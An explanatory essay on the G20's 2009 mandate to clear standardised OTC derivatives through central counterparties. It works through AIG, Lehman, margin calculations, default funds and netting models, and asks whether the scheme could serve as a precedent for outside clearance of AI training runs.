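# Mandatory clearing of derivatives since 2009 as a precedent for third-party clearing of AI training and deployment

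## How derivatives were traded before 2009, and what the G20 decided in Pittsburgh

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the chance that a borrower defaults. Two parties can trade one on an exchange or privately, which is called over-the-counter (OTC) trading. A central counterparty, or clearing house, is a firm that becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, and guarantees both sides of each contract. Until 2009, the parties to an OTC contract mostly decided for themselves whether to use one. In September of that year, the leaders of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, met in Pittsburgh and agreed that all standardised OTC derivatives should go through central counterparties.

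Governments have seldom made private firms deal through an intermediary on this scale to protect people outside the deal. The Pittsburgh pledge is therefore a natural precedent to examine when asking whether a similar rule could work for AI training runs and deployments. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute provider rents out the computing capacity on which developers train and run models, and a compute contract is an agreement by which an AI developer rents or reserves that capacity. Like a large derivative, a large compute contract is a private deal that outsiders mostly cannot see, and its consequences could hurt people who never signed it. No published proposal appears to apply the Pittsburgh mandate to AI by name, so the comparison has to be checked part by part.

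### Two meanings of "clearing"

The word "clearing" can mislead in the comparison with AI. In finance, it means passing a contract through a central counterparty, or clearing house, which takes on the risk that a party fails to pay. The clearing house does not judge whether the contract is a good idea, so a bank can clear a foolish bet on interest rates as long as it keeps meeting the demands for collateral.

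Safety clearance means permission from an independent body before a training run or deployment may go ahead. It is closer to the approval a drug company needs from a medicines regulator than to derivatives clearing. The body judges only the merits of the proposed run or deployment, and it does not normally pay for the damage if it judges wrongly.

The G20 leaders called for financial clearing, whereas people who want an outside check on AI training mostly want safety clearance. Much of a clearing house's discipline comes from having its own and its members' money behind every contract it accepts. It guards against financial losses, which its staff can calculate each evening and cover with collateral. It is not obvious that anything comparable could back an AI model.

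### One swap, and what is at risk in it

The most common OTC derivative is the interest rate swap. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a rate that moves with the market, and fears that rates will rise. It agrees a five-year swap with a bank. Each year the company owes the bank a fixed 4 per cent on $100 million, and the bank owes the company the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate is 3 per cent that year, the company pays the bank the difference, $1 million, and if it is 5 per cent, the bank pays the company $1 million. The two sides never exchange the $100 million, which is called the notional amount and is used only to calculate the payments.

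On the day they sign, neither side would pay anything to change places with the other, so the swap is worth zero. Now let rates rise at once, so that a new five-year swap costs a fixed 5 per cent. The company's old swap saves it $1 million a year for five years, and those savings, discounted at 5 per cent, are worth

$1m × (1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴ + 1/1.05⁵) ≈ $4.3m.

If the bank fails at that point, the company must replace the contract at the new rate and is about $4.3 million worse off. This is counterparty risk, the danger that the other side of a contract cannot perform when the contract has become valuable. The amount at risk that day is a little over 4 per cent of the $100 million notional amount, but it can grow. The clearing house manages this risk with variation margin, which settles each change in value as it happens, and initial margin, which covers further changes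 after a default.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects statistics for the world's central banks, put the notional amount of all OTC derivatives at $683.7 trillion at the end of June 2008. Newspapers usually quoted this figure, but BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008* (2008) recommended gross market value, the cost of replacing all the contracts, as a better gauge of market risk. Gross market value was $20.4 trillion, or 3 per cent of the notional amount. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Over the next six months, notional amounts fell by 13.4 per cent to $592.0 trillion, partly because dealers cancelled contracts that offset one another. Gross market value rose by 66.5 per cent to $33.9 trillion, according to BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2008* (2009), so firms stood to lose much more if their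 counterparties failed.

These totals did not show who owed what to whom. Each firm knew its own contracts, but no public register combined this information. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, found that a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to determine what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created. This was partly due to an old assumption that the contracts needed no rules of their own because supervisors already watched the institutions that dealt in them. But according to a speech published by the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, dealers had emerged as affiliates of insurers and investment banks and were lightly supervised at best. The speech gave the derivatives arm of American International Group (AIG) as its example.

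### AIG: losses that nobody had collected

AIG was an insurance group with about $1 trillion in assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's loss if a bond or loan defaults. By the end of 2007 it had sold this protection on a notional $527 billion of debt. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) shows that most of these swaps did little harm. About $379 billion covered corporate loans and prime mortgages, mainly for European banks that wanted to reduce their capital requirements, and that portion lost 0.1 per cent of its notional value in 2008. The trouble came from $78 billion of swaps on multisector collateralised debt obligations, which are securities that bankers assembled from pools of mortgages and other debts.

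As house prices fell, those swaps moved against AIG. Most of its contracts did not require full variation margin, under which AIG would have paid each loss in cash as it arose. Goldman Sachs could call for collateral only once the insured assets had lost more than 4 per cent of their value, so long as AIG kept its AA credit rating; for the French bank Société Générale the threshold was 8 per cent. Some contracts provided for no collateral at all. McDonald and Paulson point out that such an unpaid loss is economically a loan from the counterparty to AIG. A downgrade of AIG would also lower the thresholds and bring the postponed demands forward all at once.

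On 15 September 2008 all three big rating agencies downgraded AIG. McDonald and Paulson traced what its counterparties had demanded on the multisector swaps, and what AIG had managed to post:

| Date (2008) | Collateral called ($bn) | Collateral posted ($bn) | Shortfall ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
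| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

The calls rose by $8.6 billion between the Friday and the Monday. On 16 September the New York Fed gave the company an emergency loan. The federal aid authorised for it eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to *Financial Crisis* (2011), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

Supervision did not make up for the lack of collateral. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency responsible for AIG, looked briefly at the swaps in July 2007 and judged the risk too small to measure. A week later Goldman sent its first demand for collateral. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in its chapter on the bailout, titled *September 2008*, that AIG failed primarily because it had sold the swaps "without putting up initial collateral, setting aside capital reserves, or hedging its exposure".

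But the AIG case is a weaker argument for compulsory clearing than it looks. AIG had a second source of losses of similar size. Its life insurance companies lent out securities and put the cash they received into mortgage-related investments, losing about $21 billion in 2008. McDonald and Paulson attribute at least $58 billion of the government's assistance to this business, which clearing derivatives would not have affected. The swaps would also have been hard to clear. The underlying securities hardly traded, so AIG and its counterparties argued for months over what they were worth, and a clearing house needs an agreed price to work out how much margin to call. AIG's worst contracts plainly lacked prompt collateral, which a rule could have required with or without a central counterparty.

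### Lehman: the same bank, cleared and uncleared

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, the day before the AIG rescue. Its failure offers a clearer comparison of cleared and uncleared contracts, because the same firm held both. CCP Global's *The Lehman Case*, an account by the clearing houses' own association, puts Lehman's derivatives book at 906,000 transactions with a notional value of about $35 trillion, most of them bilateral. To settle the bilateral trades, the people winding up the bank had to reconcile the records, value each trade and agree a net sum with each counterparty. This took years and involved lawsuits over counterparties' calculations.

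The London clearing house LCH.Clearnet (now LCH) took under three weeks to resolve the interest rate swaps that Lehman had cleared through its SwapClear service. The portfolio held 66,390 trades with a total notional value of $9 trillion. According to De Terán's (2008) reconstruction in the newspaper *Financial News*, LCH.Clearnet declared Lehman in default at 09:15 on the Monday, and by 09:40 six traders seconded from member banks had begun hedging, adding trades whose gains would offset losses on the old ones. Once they had removed most of the market risk, LCH.Clearnet split the portfolio by currency and auctioned the five parts to other members between 24 September and 3 October. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008) reported that the margin Lehman had posted more than covered the cost, and that the default fund, to which all members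 contribute, stayed untouched.

How much of the margin went is less certain than the usual figure suggests. CCP Global has SwapClear holding $2 billion of Lehman's initial margin and using 35 per cent of it, which would be $700 million. But LCH's *Risk Management* page attaches the same 35 per cent to "all assets held at LCH", a wider pool that took in Lehman's positions in shares, energy and metals as well. In an interview with Energy Risk (2010), LCH.Clearnet likewise spoke of about a third of the initial margin on a $10 trillion portfolio, with the other two thirds going back to Lehman's administrator. The safe reading is that roughly a third of everything Lehman had lodged with the clearing house was enough to close out everything it had there. (The $2 billion, incidentally, is about one fiftieth of 1 per cent of the $9 trillion, which says a good deal about notional amounts.)

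Pooling across markets also helped the result. Roger Liddell, then chief executive of LCH.Clearnet, said it was a "massive, massive benefit" to discover that margin left over in one market could cover risk in another. Varma, a finance professor, quotes the remark in a blog post, *Revisiting CME and LCH handling of Lehman default*, and adds that luck played a part. LCH.Clearnet had planned to transfer its energy contracts to a rival clearing house that weekend, but on Sunday evening the firms and the British regulator postponed the transfer, so Lehman's energy margin was still there on Monday. The staff needed the extra margin. By de Terán's account, they lost about 36 hours on the futures side because Lehman had mixed clients' positions with its own and they could not get at the records.

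In Chicago, the margin on Lehman's interest rate positions was not enough. The exchange group CME had to pay the firm that took them over about 1.5 times the collateral held against them, and Varma, in *Lehman and the Derivative Exchanges*, suggests that only surplus collateral in other asset classes spared CME a possible large loss. Most of the detailed accounts of the London success also come from LCH, its member banks or its trade association. The basic contrast still holds, because Lehman's cleared swaps had new owners by early October 2008 and no other member of SwapClear had lost money on them.

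### Why voluntary clearing left gaps

SwapClear had been open since 1999, and by 2008 banks were using it to clear about half of the world's swaps between them without being required to. The other half remained uncleared, as did most trades between banks and their clients. More than a year after Lehman's failure, LCH.Clearnet (2009) still listed a service designed for the "buy-side", meaning investors such as pension funds and asset managers, among its future plans.

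One explanation is that the two parties to a contract do not bear all the losses if one of them defaults. Six banks accounted for $10 billion of the $11.4 billion in collateral that AIG had failed to post on 16 September 2008. McDonald and Paulson calculated how much those banks would have had to sell if they had lost that money and wanted to restore their previous ratio of equity to assets. Société Générale, with a shortfall equal to 7.6 per cent of its equity, would have had to sell $128 billion of assets, and the six banks together $312 billion. In the markets of that month, sales on that scale would have pushed down prices for everyone else who held the same assets. When a bank and its customer decide whether to clear a trade, they weigh the cost of margin against their own safety. They have no reason to count the losses of those other holders, or of the taxpayers who paid to prevent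 them. Economists call such losses externalities, which are the usual justification for making a private precaution compulsory.

The other explanation is that dealers, the large banks on one side of most OTC trades, held clearing back because it threatened their profits from clients. A client who cannot see what anyone else paid that morning is in a poor position to bargain with a dealer. Clearing does not by itself publish prices, but it pushes contracts towards common terms that clients can compare. It also lets clients trade with firms whose credit they would not otherwise trust, which opens the business to competitors. This is an argument from incentives, and evidence that dealers held clearing back for this reason is harder to find, but it fits the pattern of their behaviour. Dealers took part in clearing where it served them. De Terán lists lower exposure to one another and substantial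 reductions in capital charges among the benefits. In return, they had to lend staff in a default, bid in the auctions and take on a failed member's risk. They had much less reason to hurry to clear trades with clients, where opacity earned them money.

Some people doubted that swaps needed a clearing mandate. Hennessey (2011), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, rejected the inquiry commission's majority view and argued that derivatives not tied to credit had played no meaningful part in causing the crisis. Those derivatives include interest rate swaps, which were the largest part of the market that a clearing rule would reach. The objection is serious because, if it is right, the G20 aimed its rule largely at contracts that had caused little trouble, since those were the ones a clearing house could handle. A defender can reply that swaps caused little trouble in September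 2008 partly because banks had already cleared so many of them, and that unwinding $9 trillion of Lehman's swaps one counterparty at a time could have gone badly. This reply is plausible, but it is a stronger argument for clearing than for making clearing mandatory.

### The Pittsburgh text

The leaders issued their statement on 25 September 2009. The passage on OTC derivatives is only a few sentences long and sets out four duties:

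- Parties should trade standardised contracts on exchanges or electronic platforms, "where appropriate".
- They should clear standardised contracts through central counterparties.
- They should report OTC contracts, standardised or not, to trade repositories, which are central databases of trades.
- Contracts that stay outside central clearing should carry higher capital requirements.

The first two had a deadline, "by end-2012 at the latest".

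The duties reinforce one another. Reporting would give supervisors the overview of contracts that the New York Fed lacked in August 2008. The capital charge, the fourth duty, would make it expensive to keep a contract out of the clearing house and would put some protection behind contracts that no clearing house could accept. It is the duty most directly relevant to AIG's multisector swaps.

The statement was not legally binding, and the leaders created no treaty, no penalty for missing the deadline and no court to hear complaints. They asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that they had set up that spring, to assess regularly how far members had carried out the reforms and whether the reforms were enough. Kokotsis's *The G20 Pittsburgh Summit Commitments*, compiled at the University of Toronto, lists 128 commitments from the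 summit. It places derivatives under a call for finance ministers and central bank governors to agree on a framework of reform.

The FSB had to rely on peer pressure. Six weeks after the summit, the G20's *Progress Report on the Economic and Financial Actions* (2009), which the British government prepared as chair, described how this would work. Members had agreed to review one another periodically, with some reviews covering a single country and others a single topic across all countries. The first country reviews would start before the end of the year. National authorities would apply the common standards, and they had promised to do so in a way that avoided "regulatory arbitrage", the practice of moving business to wherever the rules are weakest. The inquiry commission judged that AIG had done this when it located much of its swap business in London under a weak American supervisor.

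The leaders also did not define "standardised", the word that determined which contracts the trading and clearing duties covered. If it meant a contract on common legal terms, a dealer might escape the duties by shifting a payment date. It could also mean a contract that a clearing house could price every day and sell off quickly after a default. Somebody would then have to judge each type of contract, and it mattered a great deal whether that was a regulator or the clearing house that would earn the fees. National and European rule-makers settled the question only in later laws.

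## How a clearing house takes over a contract: novation, margin and the default fund

A clearing house can safely guarantee other firms' contracts only if it can price every contract daily and replace it within days. Interest rate swaps are well suited to both, so the process is easiest to follow by tracing one swap through SwapClear, the London service that closed out Lehman's positions.

Suppose the fixed rate on a new five-year swap is 3 per cent. Bank A agrees to pay Bank B 3 per cent a year on $100 million for five years, and B agrees to pay A the market rate on the same amount. If rates rise, A gains and B loses.

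### From agreement to novation

A and B agree on the terms and then submit the trade to SwapClear. Both must be clearing members, which are firms that deal directly with the clearing house and have agreed to share its losses. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Assessment of LCH Limited's SwapClear Service*, with figures from September 2020, a member needs at least $50 million of net capital, suitable payment arrangements and experienced staff. It must also show that it can value a failed member's portfolio and bid for it.

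A company that wants to hedge a loan rarely qualifies for membership of a clearing house, so it goes through a member bank. Under the usual arrangement outside the United States, the bank holds one contract with the clearing house and an equal and opposite contract with the company. If the company stops paying, the bank still owes the clearing house the full amount. LCH had 185 members across all its services at the end of March 2024, according to its *CPMI-IOSCO PFMI Self-Assessment 2024* (2024).

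European rules give SwapClear ten seconds to accept or reject the trade. In most cases it accepts if each bank has already lodged enough collateral to cover the extra margin. A bank that is slightly short can still have the trade accepted, up to a tolerance limit that depends on LCH's credit score for that bank. A separate £600 million part of the default fund backs this brief credit, and no member may use more than half of it. Smaller trades from electronic platforms skip the check, and the members pay any margin due at the next call.

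If SwapClear accepts the trade, novation follows. The contract between A and B ends, and two new contracts simultaneously replace it, one between A and the clearing house and the other between B and the clearing house (Steigerwald, *Central Counterparty Clearing*, chapter, Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2013). Under the rulebook of SGX, the Singapore exchange group, both new contracts carry the same terms as the original. A therefore still pays 3 per cent and receives the market rate, but it now deals with the clearing house and has no further claim on B. Once LCH has accepted a trade, it cannot withdraw its acceptance.

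The clearing house now has a balanced position. It receives 3 per cent from A and pays 3 per cent to B, and it passes the market rate from B to A. A change in interest rates costs it nothing as long as both banks pay, but it has taken on the risk that one of them does not.

Some markets use a different legal device, the open offer. The clearing house commits in advance to qualifying trades, so it becomes the counterparty at the moment the buyer and seller agree. They never have a contract with each other, so there is nothing to novate. Under European reporting guidance, reproduced by Better Regulation, the recorded times of execution and clearing should be identical for an open offer, whereas under novation clearing comes after execution. Until novation occurs, each party remains exposed to the other, as the Australian exchange group ASX notes in its description of the process. This delay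 can matter enough that *The Counterparty Gap* (2016), a paper on repos (short-term loans secured on bonds) from the trade association ICMA, called for clearing houses' acceptance times to be recorded and shown to users.

### Variation margin

Traders measure small changes in interest rates in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point. If the five-year swap rate rises by one basis point, a new swap costs $10,000 a year more than the one A already has. Discounted at 3 per cent, five years of that saving are worth

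$10,000 × (1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + 1/1.03³ + 1/1.03⁴ + 1/1.03⁵) ≈ $45,800,

or about $46,000 in round figures. Suppose the rate rises by 10 basis points on the first day. B's side of the swap has lost about $460,000. B pays that sum to the clearing house as variation margin, and the clearing house pays it to A.

The payment brings the amount at risk back to roughly zero. If B fails the next morning, A has already received its gain in cash, and the clearing house is exposed only to later changes in rates. Unlike AIG's contracts, a cleared swap has no threshold below which losses can accumulate, so the clearing house and a member that cannot bear its losses both find out within a day.

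All of this depends on a price that both sides accept. For swaps, LCH collects quotes from brokers and dealers and checks them for stale figures and implausibly large moves. It calls variation margin at least once a day and takes it only in cash. It also recalculates positions during the day and demands more margin from any member whose total liability has passed a set limit, but it does not return margin during the day to members whose requirements have fallen.

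### Initial margin

After a default, the clearing house needs several days to replace the failed member's contracts, and initial margin has to cover whatever prices do in the meantime. A simple version of the calculation is

initial margin = z × σ × √T × V

where σ is the standard deviation of daily changes in the swap rate, T is the number of days needed to close out the position, V is the change in the swap's value per basis point, and z sets the level of confidence. For 99 per cent confidence z is 2.326, because a normally distributed variable exceeds its average by more than 2.326 standard deviations only 1 per cent of the time. With a daily standard deviation of 6 basis points and a five-day close-out,

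2.326 × 6 × √5 × $46,000 ≈ $1.44 million.

This is enough to cover a rise in rates of about 31 basis points. A posts the same amount as B because A would lose money if rates fell, and either bank might fail.

The square root comes from an assumption that one day's movement gives no information about the next. The variances of five independent days add up, so the standard deviation grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, rather than 5. The formula also assumes that changes follow a normal distribution, volatility stays constant, the swap loses the same $46,000 for each successive basis point, and the clearing house can sell at the quoted price. These assumptions are least reliable in a crisis, when large moves tend to follow one another and buyers disappear.

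LCH's own model avoids some of them. It replays ten years of rate movements, scaled to reflect current volatility, and sets margin to cover five-day losses with 99.7 per cent confidence. For clients' positions, margin covers seven-day losses, because the clearing house may first try to move the positions to another member. Putting those settings into the simple formula would raise the margin on the example swap to about $1.70 million for a member and $2.0 million for a client. The Reserve Bank of Australia adds that a floor, partly based on data from the 2008 crisis, stops margin from falling too far in quiet periods. LCH also charges extra for positions that are large, hard to sell or held by a member with a weak credit score. A May 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, describes the same 99.7 per cent standard at LCH's sister company, LCH SA.

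### When a member fails

Suppose B misses a margin call some months later. A missed payment is normally enough for LCH to declare a default, and its rules allow it to act earlier if a member seems likely to become unable to pay. LCH's chief executive calls together a crisis team, which brings in LCH staff and, for swaps, traders on loan from other members. Those traders work for the clearing house during the default and must keep what they see confidential.

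B's failure has unbalanced the clearing house's position. It still receives 3 per cent from A and pays A the market rate, so it loses money if rates rise. The group first hedges this risk by agreeing a new swap with another bank, in which the clearing house pays the fixed rate. It then auctions B's side of the old swap and the hedge as a package to the remaining members. The hedge makes the package easier to sell because the package's value hardly changes while members work out their bids. Rates have risen since B's last payment, so the members will want to be paid for taking over a losing swap, and the one that asks for least wins. After the auction, the clearing house is balanced again and A's contract has continued without interruption.

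At least once a year, LCH runs a drill in which members must load a made-up portfolio into their systems, price it and bid on it. A SwapClear member that performs badly or fails to take part can face suspension. In a real default, members also have a financial reason to bid sensibly, because a poor auction result may cost them their own contributions to the default fund.

If rates rise by 20 basis points between B's last payment and the hedge, the loss is about $920,000, and B's initial margin covers it. A rise of 50 basis points would bring the loss to $2.3 million, which is more than B posted. The table shows who would pay. All of its figures are invented except the initial margin.

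| Order | Source of money | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's initial margin | $1,440,000 | $1,440,000 |
| 2 | B's contribution to the default fund | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | The clearing house's own capital | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 | Other members' contributions to the fund | $4,000,000 | $460,000 |
| 5 | Further calls on the other members | $4,000,000 | none |
| 6 | Cuts to the gains of winning members, then cancellation of contracts | varies | none |

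The defaulter pays first, which gives each member a reason to limit its own risks. The clearing house's capital is used next, before the money of members who did not default. The Reserve Bank of Australia put this capital at €67.6 million for LCH's interest rate services in September 2020, when the default fund behind them held £6 billion. The capital was about 1 per cent of the fund, too little to absorb a large loss, so its main use is to give the clearing house's owners something to lose if they set margins too low.

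Once a default has used up a quarter of the fund, LCH can ask each surviving member for up to the amount of its original contribution again. It can do this for no more than three defaults in six months. If that money runs out too, LCH starts to cut the variation margin it pays to members whose positions have gained. A might then be owed $460,000 for the day and receive only part of it, even though it has met every obligation. These cuts can last for ten days, or less if any SwapClear member's losses from them reach £200 million or twice its fund contribution, whichever is higher. The members then vote on whether to continue. The vote passes if more than half of them take part and more than 75 per cent of the votes, weighted by fund contributions, are in favour. If it fails, LCH closes the service. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, closing SwapClear would mean terminating every outstanding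 contract and working out a single sum owed to or by each member.

A clearing house promises to perform every contract, but its rules also cover what happens when it cannot, and the losses then return to the firms that thought they had passed them on. Steigerwald writes that central clearing does not eliminate risk, and that it concentrates much of the remaining risk in one institution.

### Covering the two largest members

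International standards partly determine how big the default fund should be. Two committees, one of central banks and the other of securities regulators, published standards for clearing houses in April 2012. Their summary (CPSS-IOSCO 2012) sets a minimum of 99 per cent confidence for initial margin. In addition, a clearing house must hold enough to survive the default of its largest member and that member's affiliates in "extreme but plausible market conditions". A clearing house that matters to the financial systems of several countries, or that handles more complex risks, must be able to survive the default of the two members that would cause the largest losses. This requirement, known as "cover two", applies to SwapClear. Clearing houses must test daily whether their resources are sufficient.

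LCH calculates the size of its default fund once a month. It estimates how much each member's positions on each recent day would lose in a set of crisis scenarios, then subtracts the margin the member had posted. For each scenario and day, it adds the two largest remaining losses. The fund is set at the highest of these totals plus 10 per cent. Suppose that in the worst case the three most exposed members would lose $900 million, $700 million and $400 million more than their margin. The fund would need to be ($900 million + $700 million) × 1.1 = $1.76 billion. If all three failed together, their uncovered losses of $2 billion would exceed the fund by $240 million.

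The largest member in this example accounts for more than 45 per cent of the fund. LCH can require such a member to post the excess, here about $108 million, as additional margin, and can reduce the shared fund by the same amount. The other members then carry less of the risk that one very large bank creates.

The number two in the cover two standard is a convention, not the result of a calculation. Banks hold similar assets and lend to one another, so they tend to get into trouble together, and more than two could default at once. The standard also depends on a judgment about what is plausible. But it ties the size of the default fund to the worst exposures in the market, which a flat membership fee would not.

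### Netting, and when clearing increases exposure

A clearing house can also reduce the amount at risk by netting, or offsetting, what parties owe one another. Suppose bank A owes bank B $10 million, B owes bank C $10 million and C owes A $10 million. Under bilateral contracts, each bank is exposed to the failure of the bank that owes it money. If all three contracts go through a clearing house, each bank owes the clearing house $10 million and is owed $10 million by it, so every balance is zero. Netting also lowers initial margin, because the clearing house charges it on each member's net position.

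But clearing can break up netting that already exists. Suppose A owes B $10 million on interest rate swaps and B owes A $10 million on credit default swaps. One agreement between them can offset the two debts. If only the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, the exposures grow even though the contracts are otherwise unchanged. B is then exposed to A on the interest rate swaps, the clearing house is exposed to B, and A is exposed to the clearing house, each for $10 million.

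In *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, Duffie and Zhu (2011) calculated which effect is larger. Their model has N dealers who all trade with one another in K classes of derivatives. In each class, the value of one dealer's position with another is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and all these values are independent. A dealer has an exposure only when the net value is in its favour, so the average exposure on a net position with standard deviation s is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s.

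When two dealers net K classes against each other, the standard deviation of the balance is σ√K. Each dealer has N − 1 such relationships, so its total average exposure is proportional to

(N − 1)√K.

Now move one class to a clearing house. The dealer nets the remaining K − 1 classes with each of its counterparties as before. In the cleared class it has a single balance that combines N − 1 positions. The total becomes

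(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1).

Clearing reduces the dealer's average exposure only if the second expression is smaller than the first, which works out as

K < N² / (4(N − 1)).

With two classes, the condition holds only when there are at least seven dealers, and with four classes, only when there are at least fifteen. The table below gives the totals for a few cases, in units of σ/√(2π).

| Dealers | Classes | No clearing | One class cleared |
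|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5.66 | 6.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 8.49 | 8.45 |
| 10 | 4 | 18.00 | 18.59 |
| 20 | 4 | 38.00 | 37.27 |

The changes are small in either direction, so a modest change in the assumptions can reverse the answer. The calculation assumes that all classes are equally risky. If the cleared class in the ten-dealer case had three times the standard deviation of each of the others, clearing it would reduce the total from 31.2 to 24.6. This is relevant to interest rate swaps, the largest part of the market. The calculation also assumes that gains and losses in different classes are independent. If a dealer's gains in one class usually came with gains in the others, there would be little to offset between them, so clearing one class separately would lose less of the benefit of netting. It would lose more if dealers held one class to hedge another.

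Duffie and Zhu show that clearing different classes of derivatives in separate clearing houses always produces larger exposures than clearing them together in one. For ten dealers and two cleared classes, total exposure is 6.00 with two clearing houses and 4.24 with one. Competition between clearing houses may lower fees, but it reduces netting.

In *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, Garratt and Zimmerman later modelled more general networks, because dealers do not all trade equally with one another. They found that when a few dealers trade many classes, clearing one class increases both the average exposure and its variance. In some intermediate cases the average rises while the variance falls, so whether clearing helps depends on how much extra exposure a dealer will accept to make it more predictable. *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central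 Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)*, a summary on the legal news site FindKnowDo, adds that Garratt and Zimmerman thought a clearing house unlikely to help in a network that relies on a few key firms. Derivatives markets are rather like such a network, with a small group of large dealers at their centre.

Kubitza, Getmansky Sherman and Pelizzon added loss sharing among members and studied extreme events that move the whole market. In their model, traders whose positions are mostly in one direction face substantially more counterparty risk with clearing than without it. They post more initial margin and therefore pay a larger share when members divide a loss. Traders with balanced portfolios benefit. A dealer who buys from one client and sells to another is close to balanced, whereas a pension fund that hedges its liabilities is not, so clearing can benefit the dealer while leaving the pension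 fund with more risk.

These models compare exposures and leave out some of what clearing does. Duffie and Zhu's condition omits collateral, daily payment of losses and an organised auction after a default, which were the protections that worked in Lehman's case. The condition is therefore a poor argument against clearing as such, but it does show that sending a class of contracts through a clearing house does not always reduce the amount at risk. The effect depends on how many firms take part and how much of their business goes through the same clearing house.

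### What can go through a clearing house

The procedure for B's swap worked because the swap had particular properties. Other contracts lack these properties, and any new activity that somebody wants to clear may lack them too.

The most basic requirement for clearing a contract is a frequent and credible price, which AIG's worst swaps lacked. Without one, the clearing house has no history of price changes from which to calculate initial margin. When every price source fails, LCH uses the last known price until it finds a replacement. If it finds none, it can suspend the contract from clearing. Australia's Council of Financial Regulators expected the same problem to limit the G20's pledge. Its *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives in Australia* (2011) judged that regulators were unlikely to require clearing for complex or illiquid products.

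The contract must also be replaceable. Another bank can take over B's side of the swap because the swap only requires payments on fixed dates, and A does not care which bank makes them. The clearing house needs to find that bank within about five days, because its margin covers only that long. A contract to build a particular factory or to supply one firm's specialist knowledge would be much harder to auction, and having a price for it would not help much if only one company could do the work.

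A clearing house needs several solvent members to bid in its auctions, contribute to the default fund and take over a failed member's clients. A market with three participants could legally have a clearing house, but the default of one would leave only two bidders, and the default of two would leave the third with nobody to share the loss. Even 185 firms are a weak guarantee if they hold similar positions and the same shock makes them run out of cash in the same week.

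Finally, the losses have to be in money, and somebody has to be able to estimate their size beforehand. Collateral can fully compensate A because A's loss is a sum of money. The clearing house can ask for $1.44 million because ten years of data show how far swap rates tend to move in a week. No comparable calculation exists for an injury that money cannot repair, or for one with no history from which to estimate its size. Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI are of this kind, so this condition is likely to be harder to meet than the others.

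Margin would be of little use if a court could undo a novation after a bankruptcy or stop the clearing house from using the defaulter's collateral. LCH therefore gets an outside lawyer's opinion on its rules before it admits a member from a new country, and it has obtained legal advice on more than twenty jurisdictions.

Before LCH clears a new type of contract, it considers whether it can value the contract, calculate margin for it and test how it would behave in a crisis. It assesses members on their capital, credit, payment systems and ability to bid. It also monitors whether a member's positions have become too large for its resources, and can demand more collateral or restrict further trading. These checks are strict, and apart from compliance with international sanctions they all concern whether the clearing house will get its money. Steigerwald notes that a clearing house's incentives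 may not match the aims of public policy, and that regulation may have to correct for this.

The clearing house often cannot judge a trade's purpose, because member banks can pool their clients' positions in a shared account and do not have to tell LCH who those clients are. LCH can calculate the exact margin on a position without knowing whose it is.

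## Turning the pledge into law, 2010 to 2016

The G20 leaders had left "standardised" undefined, and nobody could enforce a duty to clear standardised contracts until regulators gave the word a meaning. In April 2010 a working group of central banks, securities regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive, took up the problem for the Financial Stability Board. Its report, the FSB's *Implementing OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2010), came out that October with 21 recommendations. It told regulators to consider three things about a contract:

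- how far its terms and processing follow a common pattern
- how deep and liquid its market is
- whether fair, reliable and generally accepted prices exist for it

The regulator therefore had to ask whether a clearing house could measure, model and manage the contract's risk, as well as whether the contract used common legal wording. In practice, a contract counted as standardised if a clearing house could price it every day and sell it after a default. A dealer could not avoid clearing by shifting a payment date, because the FSB accepted that dates and maturities could vary within an agreed range.

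The liquidity test concerned whether the clearing house could find buyers for a member's contracts if that member failed. The FSB did not require a market to stay liquid in every crisis, because members can agree beforehand to take a share of the failed firm's contracts if an auction fails. It accepted prices based on dealers' quotes and, more cautiously, on models. New products and contracts whose value can jump suddenly were poor candidates for clearing.

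Regulators, not clearing houses, were to decide which products firms must clear. But the FSB also advised them never to make a clearing house accept a product whose risk it could not manage. If a product seemed suitable for clearing but no clearing house offered it, the regulator should find out why, and might then offer incentives or restrict trading in it.

The FSB doubted that dealers' promises and higher capital charges would be enough without a legal duty to clear. The 14 largest dealers had promised to clear more than 90 per cent of new "eligible" interest rate derivatives, and by July 2010 they had reached 93 per cent. But a trade was eligible only if both parties already belonged to a clearing house that accepted it. The FSB roughly estimated that clearing houses held 31 per cent of all outstanding interest rate derivatives.

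### The American route

Congress had already acted by then. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it unlawful to enter into certain swaps without submitting them to a clearing house, and left it to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to say which. A clearing house must send the CFTC every type of swap it plans to accept, and the CFTC then has 90 days to decide whether clearing should be compulsory. It can also open a review itself. Either way it starts from products, and for products that clearing houses have submitted, the Act lists five factors to weigh:

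1. the amount outstanding, trading liquidity and adequate pricing data
2. whether clearing houses have the rules, capacity, expertise and resources to clear the product on its usual terms
3. the effect on systemic risk, given the size of the market and the clearing house's resources
4. the effect on competition, including clearing fees
5. reasonable legal certainty about what happens to customers' positions and money if a clearing house or a member becomes insolvent

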